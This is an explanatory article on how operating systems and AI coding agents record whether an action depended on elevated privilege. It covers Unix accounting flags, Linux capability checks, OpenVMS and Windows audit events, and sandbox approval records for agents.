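# Audit logging of actions that depend on elevated privilege in software and AI agents

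## What it means for an action to depend on elevated privilege

An audit log is a record, kept by an operating system, database or other program, of what its users and the programs acting for them have done. Some logged actions succeeded only because whoever performed them had more than ordinary rights, as when an administrator replaces a system file or an AI coding agent runs a command outside the limits its user set. Software designers have marked such actions since at least 1979, when Unix accounting had a one-bit flag for them, and by 2026 coding agents were emitting their own permission records. But "this action used special rights" can mean several things, and a log entry often doesn't show which one applies.

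A *principal* is the user, program or agent on whose authority the system checks an action. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they defined an access control list as a list of the principals authorized to use some object. A *privilege* is a right to do something that the system's ordinary permission rules would refuse. A principal's *baseline permissions* are the rights it has without elevation, and an *escalation* is a temporary or per-action grant of rights beyond them, as when a user runs a single command as administrator. The *audit trail* is the ordered set of log entries from which a reviewer reconstructs who did what. A *privilege-use record* is a log entry showing that an action used a privilege and, ideally, which one.

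### An administrator reads two files

Suppose an administrator logs in to a Linux machine with full rights and reads two files. The first, `/etc/passwd`, lists the machine's accounts, and anyone may read it. The second, `/etc/shadow`, holds their hashed (scrambled) passwords. Indiana University's *About shadow passwords* explains that the hashes were put in a separate file that only the administrator can read because guessing programs can crack commonly chosen passwords, often within a few hours. The older file stayed where it was because it contains more than password information. The Linux manual page *shadow(5)* warns that regular users must not be able to read the shadow file if passwords are to stay secure.

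The administrator read both `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/shadow` with the same full rights, and both reads succeeded. If the administrator had logged in as an ordinary user, the system would have allowed the read of `/etc/passwd` but refused the read of `/etc/shadow`, so only the second read depended on elevated privilege. A log that records only the user and the command does not show which read depended on it.

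The difference arises in the *permission check*, when the system compares a request with its rules and allows or refuses it. Every Linux file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, and the manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes how the check uses them. The first three bits apply if the process runs under the owner's user ID, the next three if it instead belongs to the file's group, and the last three to everyone else. Each set has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for executing. Administrators write the bits as octal digits. For example, 0644 lets the owner read and write and everyone else only read, 0600 lets only the owner read or write, and 0000 grants nothing to anyone.

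On a traditional Unix system, the *superuser*, whose account name is root and whose user ID is 0, bypasses all file permissions. Linux divides root's power into separate rights called capabilities, two of which matter for reading files. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses read, write and (with a small exception) execute checks. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH bypasses only the checks on reading files and on reading and searching directories. In *capabilities(7)*, "DAC" stands for discretionary access control, which here means the ordinary permission bits.

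### Held, exercised, necessary

A log may record any of three facts about a privilege. The privilege was *held* if the principal had it when the action took place, *exercised* if a permission check tested for it and found it present, and *necessary* if the action would have failed without it. The administrator held every capability during both reads, so a record of held privileges does not distinguish the two reads.

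The Linux kernel distinguishes between having a privilege and using it. In the copy of the source that zx2c4 hosts, one family of functions only reports whether a process has a capability. Another family also marks the process as having used superuser rights, on the stated assumption that it is about to use the capability.

That assumption can fail if a program checks for the privilege too early. If the kernel checked for root before it checked the permission bits, reading `/etc/passwd` would count as an exercise of privilege even though the bits alone would have allowed it. The kernel developer Kees Cook argued in a change to the source that a capability check should come last among the access tests, so that the mark appears only when success required the capability. A capability check can also succeed, and so exercise the privilege, even though the action then fails. In the kernel source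 hosted by TOMOYO, a Linux security project, a request that passes the ordinary file check must still pass any additional security module on the machine, and a module can refuse a read that a capability has just allowed.

Software can most easily log whether an action exercised elevated privilege, but reviewers usually want to know whether the privilege was necessary. How closely the two match depends on the order in which the software runs its checks.

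### The dependence test

Let *B* be the baseline permissions, *E* the extra rights that were present, and *a* the action. Write allow(*a*, *R*) for the answer that the permission rules give to action *a* when the principal has the set of rights *R*. Then *a* depends on *E* exactly when

allow(*a*, *B* ∪ *E*) = true and allow(*a*, *B*) = false.

An action is *privilege-dependent* if the system allows it with the baseline and the extra rights together but would refuse it with the baseline alone. With an ordinary account as the baseline, reading `/etc/shadow` is privilege-dependent. Reading `/etc/passwd` is not, because the baseline alone is enough. An attempt that fails even with the extra rights is not privilege-dependent under this definition, though a reviewer may well want to see it for other reasons.

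The second condition is a counterfactual, and a log normally can't capture what would have happened. File access on Linux is an exception. The kernel function that checks file permissions, which the TOMOYO copy shows in full, tries the ordinary permission bits first. If they allow the request, the function returns without checking capabilities. Otherwise, it checks whether the process has CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH or CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE. By that point the function has already computed allow(*a*, *B*) for one particular choice of *B*, so a record written at the capability check reflects the result without extra computation. Software that tests for administrator rights first, or never computes the baseline answer, gives the logger no comparable information.

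The test applies to the action performed, not its purpose. If an administrator uses root to copy a protected file, the copying depends on privilege even if an unprotected copy in another directory would have served as well. The test must also use the rules that were in force when the action occurred. A reviewer who checks last month's log against today's permission bits will get wrong answers for files whose mode has changed since.

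### The answer changes with the baseline

"Without elevation" has no definite meaning until a baseline is specified. Suppose `/etc/shadow` belongs to root and has mode 0600. If the baseline is an ordinary user account, a read by root depends on elevation, because that account cannot read the file. If the baseline is a process that runs under user ID 0 but has no capabilities, the same read does not depend on elevation, because user ID 0 owns the file and the owner's read bit is set. The kernel allows this read without checking for a capability, so a log of capability checks would not record it.

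Linux distributors have moved this boundary deliberately. *Lower Process Capabilities* (Grubb, 2009) described a change for Fedora 12 that set the shadow file to mode 0000 to limit the damage from an attacker who takes over a background service running as root. With no permission bits set, such a service can read the hashes only if it also has a capability that bypasses the bits, and Fedora was at the same time removing capabilities from services that did not need them. The change also made every successful read of the file depend on a capability. The US Defense Information Systems Agency still requires this setting in its March 2026 security guide for Red Hat's current system (*RHEL 10 must enforce mode "0000" for "/etc/shadow" to prevent unauthorized access*, 2026).

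Other systems have different defaults. OpenDev's notes on applying an equivalent rule to Ubuntu 14.04 list the default there as 0640, which also lets members of the file's group read it. The table applies the test to a read of each file, assuming that root owns the file and that no additional access list or security module affects access.

| File and mode | Baseline: ordinary user outside the file's group | Baseline: member of the file's group | Baseline: user ID 0 without capabilities |
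|---|---|---|---|
| `/etc/passwd`, 0644 | no dependence | no dependence | no dependence |
| `/etc/shadow`, 0640 | depends | no dependence | no dependence |
| `/etc/shadow`, 0600 | depends | depends | no dependence |
| `/etc/shadow`, 0000 | depends | depends | depends |

The last column matters in practice. Arch Linux's *Login impossible when root has no read permission*, a bug report with log lines from November 2024, describes two machines with root-owned shadow files. On the older machine, the file had no permission bits, and a security profile denied the password-checking program both capabilities that could have let it read the file anyway, so nobody could log in. On the other machine, the file had mode 0600 and the problem did not occur. The program therefore needed a privilege on the older machine that it did not need for the same kind of request on the other.

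A log entry that marks an action as privilege-dependent is therefore incomplete until the reader knows the baseline used for comparison. For a person who escalates from an ordinary account, the natural baseline is that account. For a service that always runs as root, it is less clear which baseline is informative, and the two reasonable candidates can give different answers about whether an action depended on elevated privilege.

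### Overlapping grants

The formula treats the extra rights as a single bundle, but reviewers often want to know which right the action needed. The obvious test is to remove one right and ask whether the action would still have succeeded. This test is misleading when grants overlap. For example, suppose a process with both CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH reads a shadow file with mode 0000. Either capability is enough for the read, so each looks unnecessary when tested separately. The read fails without both, so an administrator who removed both capabilities because of those results would break the program.

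This is the baseline problem again, because testing one grant while leaving the other in place amounts to moving the other into *B*. A more careful record would list the smallest sets of extra rights that suffice for the action. Two such sets allow reading this file, each containing one capability, while the only set that allows writing to it contains CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE.

In early 2017, the Linux kernel's file check tested for CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE before the narrower CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH. Stephen Smalley (2017), in *fs: switch order of CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH checks*, pointed out that this could cause "misleading audit messages", because the log named the broad capability for operations that might need only the narrow one. His patch reversed the order, and Paul Moore (2017) merged it into the development tree for SELinux (a Linux security module) at the end of March. No order of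 checks can establish which capability was necessary when a process holds both, but the new order made the log name the weaker sufficient one, which is a more useful default for anyone trying to trim permissions.

The reordering also produced new messages about programs that had not changed. In June 2017 a user sent Red Hat a record of SELinux refusing CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH to the login program, and said they had heard that the reordered checks were the cause. In the new order, the kernel checks for the broader capability after this narrower one is refused, so the refusal alone does not show that the read failed. The Arch Linux log has refusals of both capabilities with the same timestamp, and in that case the login did fail.

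When privileges overlap, a program can end up with a broader one than it needs. According to a configuration comment quoted in the MariaDB database's bug report *systemd CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE possibly overkill*, a helper program needs CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE to read a shadow file with mode 0, but the capability is "not needed if /etc/shadow is u+r" (readable by its owner). The reporter suggests that CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH might do instead, which would stop a database query from writing files in unexpected places.

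### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and surrounding software carries them out. A *tool call* is one request by the model to run a command, edit a file or use an outside service. It is the natural unit for an agent's audit trail, although one call may start a script that performs thousands of file and network operations.

A *sandbox* is a set of technical limits on which files, networks and system functions the agent's commands can reach. A typical sandbox lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks network access. The operating system or a similar layer enforces these limits, so they apply whatever commands the model issues.

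An *approval prompt* is the agent software's request for the user's permission to run a call that the sandbox or standing rules do not allow. The user can refuse, allow that one call, or, in many products, allow all similar calls from then on. Agent logs may contain a *decision source*, a field that records whether a setting, a user, a hook (a small script that the operator installs) or an automated reviewer allowed the call. An agent acts on *delegated authority* when it uses rights that a person or organisation has granted it, such as permission to read that person's mail.

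For an agent, *B* is what the sandbox and standing rules allow, and *E* is what the approval adds. Suppose a user approves two commands to run outside the sandbox, one that lists the files in the project folder and one that downloads a package from the internet. Both run with the wider rights, but only the download needs them, because the listing would have worked inside the sandbox. An approval in the log therefore shows that the agent had extra rights for that call, but not whether the call needed them.

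Agents also add a second layer of rules with its own baseline. A coding agent commonly runs under its user's account. If a command leaves the sandbox and reads the user's private documents, it exceeds the agent's baseline but not the user's, so the operating system writes no privilege-use record. The download is similar, since any ordinary user may fetch a package. An audit trail that covers only the operating system's privileges would miss both.

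### What reviewers gain from the distinction

An action depends on elevated privilege if the ordinary rules would have stopped it without the extra rights. If an administrator works as root all day, a record of rights held covers every command, while a record of rights needed covers only the commands that would have been refused without root. The record of rights needed also helps in applying the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder put forward in 1975 and which holds that each program and user should run with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Subject to the problem of overlaps, an administrator can use it to identify which grants are safe to withdraw, which a record of rights held does not show.

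An action's dependence on elevated privilege does not indicate wrongdoing. Changing a password is routine, but it requires rewriting the shadow file. When a user reported that security rules were blocking this, the engineer Daniel Walsh replied in Red Hat's *chpasswd and login need dac_override* (2017) that the password program did need CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, because it was rewriting a file with permissions 0000. Every successful password change on such a system depends on elevated privilege, and nearly all of them are authorised and harmless.

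Harmful actions that need no privilege are the more worrying gap, because a filter on privilege will not find them. Fedora's *CVE-2024-2905* (2024) disclosed that some Fedora CoreOS systems had world-readable shadow files. According to the Fedora patch, a regression in the software that assembles system images had created the files with the default mode 0644 instead of 0. An ordinary interactive user on an affected machine could read the password hashes without elevation, leaving no privilege-use record. Where SELinux was active, it blocked confined services and users but not unconfined ones. The advisory told administrators to set the mode back to 0000 and recommended changing all the credentials stored in the files.

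## The Unix superuser flag, 1979 to today

The one-bit flag appeared in 1979 in the Seventh Edition of Unix. It was part of the records kept by *process accounting*, which tracked how much computer time and other resources people used. According to *acct(2)* in the UNIX Programmer's Manual, when accounting was on, the kernel appended one record to an accounting file as each process (a running program) terminated. Only the superuser could turn accounting on.

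In the UNIX Programmer's Manual, *acct(5)* gives the layout of a record, which contains the first ten characters of the program's filename, the processor, starting and elapsed times, the user and group IDs, the average memory use, the number of disk blocks and the terminal. The last field is a byte of flags, of which the Seventh Edition defined two. AFORK, with the value 1, marked a process that began as a copy of another (a *fork*) and never loaded a program of its own (an *exec*). ASU, with the value 2, had the comment "used super-user privileges".

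Tribblix's *ACCT.H(3HEAD)*, a manual page for a later Unix system, lists ASU with the same value and comment. It also describes the summaries that accounting programs build from the records. These include each user's processor minutes in prime and non-prime hours, disk usage and a fee for special services. One line per process is suitable for billing, but it gives a reviewer little detail about what an administrator did.

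### How a successful check set the flag

The Seventh Edition manual describes the ASU flag in two ways on the same page. The comment describes super-user privileges as "used", but the text below it has "ever had super-user privileges", which would mean the flag records privileges held, whether or not they were used. The kernel code shows which description is closer to what the flag records.

Kernel code tested for root by calling a small function, `suser()`. In the Sixth Edition of 1975 this function only returned an answer. burrows, in *AT&T Research Unix version 6, setuid*, a forum post, reproduces it from the Lions book, a printed commentary on the Unix source. A version with the flag appears in an early kernel file from CSRG, the Berkeley group whose Unix grew out of the Seventh Edition. It has three steps:

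1. Compare the process's user ID, `u.u_uid`, with 0.
2. If they are equal, turn on the flag with `u.u_acflag |= ASU` and return 1.
3. Otherwise, store the error code EPERM ("not permitted") and return 0.

The `|=` operator turns on one bit and leaves the others unchanged, so a second successful check has no effect. When the process exits, the accounting function in *kern_resource.c*, from the same source tree, copies the whole byte into the record. A set ASU bit therefore means that at least one call to `suser()` succeeded. A process that runs as root throughout but never calls `suser()` leaves a record with the bit clear, so "ever had" is wrong for this code.

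The accounting function stores the *real* user ID, which identifies who started the process. `suser()` tests the *effective* user ID, which determines what the process may do. The two differ when an ordinary user runs a program that Unix executes with its owner's rights, such as the one for changing passwords. The flag is probably most useful to a reviewer when ASU is set on a record with an ordinary user's ID, because this points to an escalation that the user ID alone would not reveal.

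But the early Berkeley flag missed one of the most common uses of root. The `access()` function, which checks permission to read, write or execute a file, compares the user ID with 0 directly instead of calling `suser()`. A root process could therefore read every private file on the machine without setting the ASU flag.

Calling `suser()` at that point would not have helped much, because `access()` tests for root before it checks the permission bits. Nearly every program opens files, so nearly every root process would have ended with the flag set, and ASU would have added little information beyond the user ID. To make the flag useful for file access, the programmers would also have had to move the root test after the permission check.

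### The check-order rule

Unix lets only a file's owner or the superuser perform some operations, such as changing the file's permission bits. For these, the Berkeley code's `owner()` function first compares the user's ID with the file owner's, and calls `suser()`, the superuser test, only if they differ.

The same condition can be written in either order:

```c
/* Order A */
if (uid == file_owner || suser())
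    change_mode();

/* Order B */
if (suser() || uid == file_owner)
    change_mode();
```

In C, `||` means "or", and the program evaluates the right side only if the left side is false. Suppose a root process changes the mode of a file that root owns. In order A, the program compares owners first and finds a match, so it never calls `suser()` and the flag stays clear. In order B, the program calls `suser()` first, which succeeds and sets the flag. Both versions allow the change, but only order B marks it as a use of superuser privilege.

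| Process and file | Order A | Order B | Would user ID 0 without superuser powers be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root, file owned by root | allowed, flag clear | allowed, flag set | yes |
| Root, file owned by Alice | allowed, flag set | allowed, flag set | no |
| Alice, file owned by Alice | allowed, flag clear | condition true, flag clear, EPERM stored | not applicable |
| Alice, file owned by root | refused, flag clear | refused, flag clear | not applicable |

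The *check-order rule* is to test ordinary permissions first and superuser status last. Kees Cook urged the same order for capability checks. `suser()` cannot enforce the rule because it has no information about the tests around it, so the flag's accuracy depends on whether every programmer who writes a permission check in the kernel follows it.

Even order A is correct only when the baseline is a process with user ID 0 and no special powers. Suppose Alice, an administrator, logs in under her own account and then becomes root. If she changes the mode of a root-owned file, order A leaves the flag clear, although her own account could not have made the change. If she changes the mode of a file that her own account owns, order A sets the flag, although that account could have made the change. Order B sets the flag in both cases, so neither order computes the dependence test for Alice's ordinary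 account.

The third row of the table suggests that the convention had another purpose before the flag existed. In order B, Alice's call to `suser()` fails and stores EPERM, and the owner comparison then succeeds with the error code still stored. The Sixth Edition's `suser()` also stored an error when it failed, and the `setuid()` code that burrows quotes compares user IDs before calling it. The programmers may have chosen that order simply to avoid a spurious error.

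### Linux adopts the rule, then the flag

The check-order rule appeared in a Linux source comment before the standard kernel had the flag that the rule protects. At first, `suser()` was a macro, text that the compiler substitutes wherever the name occurs, and it only compared the effective user ID with 0. According to the comment, programmers should do the normal permission checks first and call `suser()` last, because the macro might one day become a subroutine that set a flag for BSD-style accounting. The Linux kernel's *patch-1.3.73 linux/include/linux/kernel.h* (1996) removed both the macro and the comment.

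Separate patches supplied the accounting in the meantime. *acct for 1.1.48* set ASU in a process's exit record if the process had the PF_SUPERPREV flag. Dyas (1995), in *bsd process accounting*, posted a version that he described as "very much ALPHA software". In his code, the kernel cleared the flag in each newly forked process and after every successful exec, set it when a superuser check succeeded, and copied it to ASU when the process exited.

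A process can load one program after another, and its accounting record contains only the name of the last one. Dyas's code cleared the mark at exec, which kept one program's use of root from appearing under another program's name. But the code wrote no record at exec, so if a process used root and then loaded a different program, the earlier use was missing from the accounting file.

Dyas's patch marked the process in both `suser()` and `fsuser()`, which the kernel used for file permission checks. The version that reached the standard kernel in March 1996 marked it only in `suser()`. The Linux kernel's *patch-1.3.73 linux/include/linux/sched.h* (1996) made `suser()` a routine that set PF_SUPERPREV on success, with a comment that again told programmers to call it last. `fsuser()` remained a macro that set nothing, so the check for overriding file permissions left no mark, much as in the early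 Berkeley kernel. The header also gave PF_SUPERPREV the value 0x100, which it already used for PF_STARTING, a mark for a process "being created", so any code that set one flag would have set the other.

In September 1997, Chris Evans asked on the Linux kernel mailing list whether overriding file permissions should count as a use of superuser privilege. Theodore Ts'o replied that it would be very simple to make `suser()` set a flag if everyone put that test at the end of a logical AND or OR. His example, order A written as a refusal, returned an error if the user IDs differed and `suser()` also failed. Evans answered that the kernel already did this for `suser()` and that he was asking about `fsuser()`. He added that a couple of places did not call `suser()` last, and that he had sent a patch to Linus Torvalds, the kernel's maintainer.

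Neither reply settles whether file overrides should count. Evans's remark about misplaced calls matters more for reading old accounting files, because the compiler does not enforce the check-order rule and an accounting record does not show which check set ASU. A reviewer therefore could not tell a process that needed root from one that had reached a badly ordered condition.

Linux later replaced `suser()` with `capable()`, which tests for one named capability, and changed the spelling of the mark to PF_SUPERPRIV. The accounting code still set ASU in the exit record of any process with this mark. The current file check tries the permission bits before any capability, so the kernel can mark file overrides without also marking every ordinary file that root opens, which was necessary to resolve Evans's question.

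### Testing a capability without marking its use

Some kernel code checks whether a process has a capability even though the process is not about to use it. Until 2008, Linux used the function `__capable()` for this, which set the PF_SUPERPRIV flag on the process it checked if the check succeeded. Howells (2008), in *Fix setting of PF_SUPERPRIV by __capable()*, replaced it with `has_capability()`, which does the check without changing the flag.

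His stated reason was a risk of corrupted data. Linux keeps many of a process's flags as bits in one word of memory. To turn on one bit, a processor reads the word, changes the bit and writes the word back. If a process was changing one of its own flags while another process tested the first one's capabilities, one write could erase the other's change.

The patch also removed a source of false accounting records. When Linux runs out of memory, it scores each candidate process to choose one to kill. The scoring code favoured privileged processes by dividing the score by four if the candidate had either of two administrative capabilities, and by four again if it had a third. These tests all used `__capable()`, so a root process could acquire PF_SUPERPRIV because the kernel had considered killing it. If the process survived and later exited normally, its record would have had ASU set even if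 it had never used a privilege.

A process could even get the mark from another process's failed request. Smack, a Linux security module, labels each process and does not let one process change another's label. Its code first tested whether the target of a request had the necessary capability, and only then refused the request if the target was a different process. This marked a privileged target for something it had not attempted and Smack had not allowed. Howells reversed the two tests and used `capable()`, which after his patch checks and marks only the running process.

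`capable()` still sets the mark before the action has succeeded, and the action can then fail, as in the code that Howells changed. A debugger needs the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability to inspect certain protected processes. The kernel checks for it with `capable()` and then passes the request to the security modules, which can still refuse. If they do, the debugger has the mark even though it never gained access.

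### Why the BSD systems stopped recording it

Berkeley's programmers had separated checking for superuser status from recording its use in a different way. In a later revision from CSRG, `suser()` takes the address of the flag byte as an argument and sets ASU only if the caller supplies one. A caller could therefore check for superuser status without setting the flag by omitting the address. FreeBSD inherited this interface, and its *suser(9)* (1996) summarises the function as "check if we are superuser and note".

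FreeBSD later stopped recording the use of superuser powers. The revised manual page hosted by man.cx still instructs programmers to call `suser()` only after exhausting other possibilities for permission, because the function is partly meant to detect whether superuser powers have been used. Under "BUGS", the same page states that the function does not record this. A revision to FreeBSD's *head/share/man/man5/acct.5* removes ASU from the list of flags that the kernel saves and describes it as "no longer supported", without giving a reason.

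NetBSD's *acct(5)* (2024) explains why NetBSD stopped recording ASU. NetBSD moved its permission decisions into a framework called kauth, in which the traditional superuser model is optional. To keep recording ASU, its developers would have had to change much of the source to pass the affected process to every authorization call. They also concluded that the flag would not reflect reality, because the decision might not have relied on the superuser model.

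The second reason is stronger. Programmers can make tedious changes if the record is worth having, but "used super-user privileges" has no clear meaning on a system where a request may not be decided by user ID 0. Linux developers faced a similar problem when they divided root's power into capabilities, and they kept the bit but broadened its meaning. PF_SUPERPRIV now shows that a process passed a test for some capability, whatever its user ID. A process that needs CAP_SYS_NICE to change another's scheduling priority gets the same mark as one that needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE to inspect another's memory. ASU is still informative on Linux, but "super-user privileges" overstates what some marked processes could do.

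OpenBSD still defines ASU but no longer uses it. According to its *acct(5)*, from version 6.8 in 2020, the flag "is never set" and remains only so that older source code still compiles. OpenBSD has added flags for other events. APLEDGE marks a process that the kernel killed for violating *pledge*, which a program uses to restrict itself to declared kinds of operation. AUNVEIL marks a process that attempted a file access blocked by *unveil*, which limits the files a program can reach.

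These flags do not replace ASU, because they record blocked attempts to exceed a limit, whereas ASU recorded successful checks for extra rights. They may well interest a security reviewer more, since a program that breaks its own declared limits is either faulty or under someone else's control, while a root process that passes a superuser check is usually working as intended. An unveil violation does not end the process, and OpenBSD's kernel can now write a record when a process misbehaves in certain ways as well as when it terminates.

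With these additions, OpenBSD has assigned all eight bits of the flag byte, including the one it never sets. The format has no room to record which privilege a process used, even if the kernel tracked it.

### What one bit per process leaves out

If root runs a backup program for six hours and its accounting record has the ASU flag set, the reviewer learns that at least one superuser check probably succeeded in that time. The flag would be the same whether the program changed the mode of one file or replaced every password on the machine. The record does not identify the action, the object or the privilege.

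The flag also has no timestamp of its own. NetBSD stores the elapsed time in 64ths of a second, using a 13-bit number and a 3-bit base-8 exponent, which can express a six-hour duration in steps of eight seconds. But the privileged action could have happened at any point in those six hours, so the reviewer needs another log to match it with a changed file.

This problem grows with the amount of work one process does. If an administrator types `chmod` to change a file's mode, the command usually runs as its own process and ends at once, so the flag applies to something close to a single action, but a database server may handle thousands of requests before it exits. The name in the record is of limited help because it doesn't include the directory or command-line arguments, and the kernel cuts it to ten characters in the Seventh Edition and eight on the system that Tribblix documents.

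An unset flag can still help someone reduce the number of programs that run as root. On Linux, a root process that ends without ASU probably passed no capability check after the kernel last cleared its mark, so it is a reasonable candidate for running without capabilities. It is a weaker candidate for running under an ordinary account, because it may depend on files that user ID 0 owns.

The Seventh Edition manual lists a known bug in which the system keeps no accounting record of programs that never terminate or are still running when it crashes. A background service that runs as root for months therefore leaves nothing to review until it stops. A nearly full disk can also create gaps. Dyas's patch suspended accounting when free space fell to 2% of the disk and resumed it at 4%, and processes that ended while it was suspended left no record.

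An intruder with root could deliberately create a gap by turning accounting off. In Dyas's code, the system call that does this requires a successful `suser()` check, which sets the ASU flag on the calling process. Accounting then stops before that process exits, so the kernel never writes the record that would have contained the flag. The kernel prints a message that accounting has stopped, but the message does not identify the user who stopped it.

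## Operating-system audit trails that name the privilege used, 1983 to today

Process accounting recorded a single bit about privilege per program run. The US Department of Defense asked for much more detail in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, published in August 1983 and adopted as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The criteria graded systems in classes from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, and C2 was the lowest class that required an audit trail.

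A C2 system had to be able to record logins, file openings, program starts and deletions, as well as "actions taken by computer operators and system administrators and/or system security officers". Every record needed the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Records of opened or deleted objects also needed the object's name. A DoD summary of the 1985 changes marks only one addition to this clause, which extended the list to "other security relevant events".

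The clause selected administrators' actions by the person's job, regardless of the right each action used. A C2 system could write complete records of an administrator reading `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/shadow` without a field showing which read depended on privilege.

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) lists five goals for an audit mechanism. The third is to reveal any use of privileges when a user takes on a function with "privileges greater than his or her own", as when a programmer becomes an administrator. This makes a violation possible even though no control has failed.

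The guide still doesn't list the privilege used among the fields a C2 record must contain, but it does require systems to be able to record when someone assumes the security administrator's role. A reviewer can tell from such an entry that the actions after it ran with extra rights, but not which of them needed those rights.

The National Computer Security Center also described two ways to limit the size of an audit trail. With *pre-selection*, an administrator chooses which events the system records. This can improve performance, but reviewers cannot recover events that the system did not record. With *post-selection*, the system records everything and the reviewer searches it later. The operating systems below rely mainly on pre-selection, so their default settings matter as much as the fields in their records.

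### OpenVMS: access "due to" a privilege

Digital Equipment Corporation developed the OpenVMS operating system for its VAX computers, and VSI now maintains it. Each file has a protection code that sets the access allowed to four categories of user: system, owner, group and world. A file can also have an access control list.

Four privileges can get a user past these protections. According to HP, a previous owner of OpenVMS, READALL and BYPASS work regardless of the object's access control list and other protections. SYSPRV and GRPPRV give the user whatever access the object's protection code allows the system category, but GRPPRV does so only for objects that belong to the user's own group.

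An administrator can ask OpenVMS to record file access gained through any of these four privileges. Digital Equipment Corp.'s help text for the `SET AUDIT` command defines the BYPASS option as "Successful object access due to the use of the BYPASS privilege". The command's separate PRIVILEGE option covers any use of a privilege, successful or not, rather than only object access that succeeded because of one.

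To support "due to", the software has to know what the ordinary rules would have decided. OpenVMS sends requests for protected objects through a common service, `$CHKPRO`, which works in this order:

1. Look for a matching entry in the access control list.
2. If the list has not granted access, check the protection code. SYSPRV and GRPPRV can add the system category's access here.
3. If the protection code does not grant access either, check the privileges that override protection.
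4. For some types of object, check alternatives, such as the operator privilege for print queues.

The service can then return flags showing which privileges the user needed to gain access. HP lists twelve such flags, including one for each of the four file privileges. Digital Equipment Corp.'s help text describes the privileges given to the service as "used as needed".

`$CHKPRO` follows the same check-order rule, but unlike `suser()`, it makes the whole decision itself, so a programmer who calls it can't put the tests in the wrong order.

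In its security guide, HP gives a sample record in which a user deletes another user's confidential file. Its main fields are these:

| Field | Value | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | 7 December 2001, 07:21:10.84 | when the access happened |
| PID | 23E00231 | which process made the request |
| Username | ABADGUY | which account it ran under |
| Image name | `DELETE.EXE`, with its full path | which program the user ran |
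| Object name | `CONFIDREVIEW.MEM`, version 1, in the RWOODS directory | which file was affected |
| Access requested | DELETE | what the program asked to do |
| Status | normal successful completion | that the system allowed it |
| Privileges used | SYSPRV | which right gained the access |

The last field has no counterpart in the C2 clause. In another sample from HP, a user called GREG reads a shared object, and the same field contains "none". A reviewer with both records could tell the privileged deletion from the ordinary read without knowing either object's permissions.

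OpenVMS also has a more useful baseline than Unix for judging whether an action needed privilege. A user who turns on SYSPRV keeps the same identity instead of becoming root, so the action is compared with what that user's own account could do. This comparison fails for administrators whose accounts already belong to the system category, because the protection code may give them access without the use of a privilege, much as root can read a file that root owns.

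The separate PRIVILEGE option deliberately leaves out some successful uses of privilege. Administrators can install a program with its own privileges, which it uses on behalf of anyone who runs it, and OpenVMS does not record successful uses of those privileges. For example, the program behind `SHOW SYSTEM` uses the WORLD privilege to list other users' processes. Records of each use would mostly show normal operation. But if an attacker exploited a flaw in an installed program, this part of the trail would miss successful uses of the privileges it was installed with.

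OpenVMS does not audit privileged file access by default. The default settings HP shows cover login failures, break-in attempts and changes to the authorization database, and HP says administrators can add auditing of elevated privilege use. HP lists privileged file access last among six kinds of auditing, with the lowest priority and the highest system overhead, because mail delivery and backups routinely use privileges and can produce many records.

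That volume can slow other work. Under the default settings in Digital Equipment Corp.'s help text, once 100 audit messages are waiting in memory, the audit server suspends any process that has submitted five or more until it has written all the messages to disk. At 300 messages, it suspends every process that has a message waiting, except those on an exclusion list. If the server runs out of memory, the administrator can have it discard new messages or crash the system. Crashing the system prevents an intruder from hiding an action by flooding the log first.

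### Windows: rights in a token

Windows gives each process an *access token*, a data structure that identifies the user, the user's groups and the privileges the process holds. Each privilege has its own name, such as SeBackupPrivilege, the right to back up files.

When a program asks Windows to check for privileges, it supplies a list. Windows sets the attribute SE_PRIVILEGE_USED_FOR_ACCESS on each listed privilege that is present and enabled in the token. Unlike the Unix flag, this attribute identifies the privilege. But it belongs to a single request and does not stay with the process, so it reaches the audit trail only if the software passes it on.

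According to Microsoft's documentation, the function that writes such a record takes the client's token, the type of access requested and the set of privileges "that the client attempted to use". The resulting event can therefore list privileges that the client only attempted to use as well as those it exercised. The calling program supplies the set, so the event's accuracy depends on that program.

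#### Four events, three meanings

Four Windows security events concern privilege. Microsoft's *Audit privilege use*, a page for older versions of Windows Server, lists the first three as 576, 577 and 578. Current versions number them 4672, 4673 and 4674.

When an account with sensitive privileges logs on, Windows writes event 4672, which lists the sensitive privileges the account holds at the start of the session. Micro Focus explained in a support note on event 576 that Windows records privileges at logon because some are used so often that recording every use would flood the log. Its example is SeChangeNotifyPrivilege, which every user normally has and which lets them pass through folders without a permission check at each level.

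Event 4673 records a call to a privileged system service. Event 4674 records a privileged operation on an object, and EventSentry's *Event ID 4674* gives its template. The values below are made up for a case in which Alice, an administrator, opens the audit settings of a payroll file:

| Field | Value | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Account Name | alice | whose rights the process used |
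| Logon ID | 0x5A31F | which session it belonged to; event 4672 for that session has the same value |
| Object Type and Name | File, `C:\Payroll\2026.xlsx` | what the operation concerned |
| Process Name | `C:\Windows\explorer.exe` | which program made the request |
| Desired Access | ACCESS_SYS_SEC | that it asked for the file's audit settings |
| Privileges | SeSecurityPrivilege | which right it used |

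Alice could not have opened the file's audit settings without SeSecurityPrivilege, because an ordinary Windows access list cannot grant access to them.

According to Microsoft, SeBackupPrivilege makes the system grant all read access to any file, whatever its access control list contains. A backup program uses the privilege in the same way whether or not its account could have read the file without it. An event that names SeBackupPrivilege would therefore show that the program used the privilege, but a reviewer would need the file's access control list to find out whether the read depended on it.

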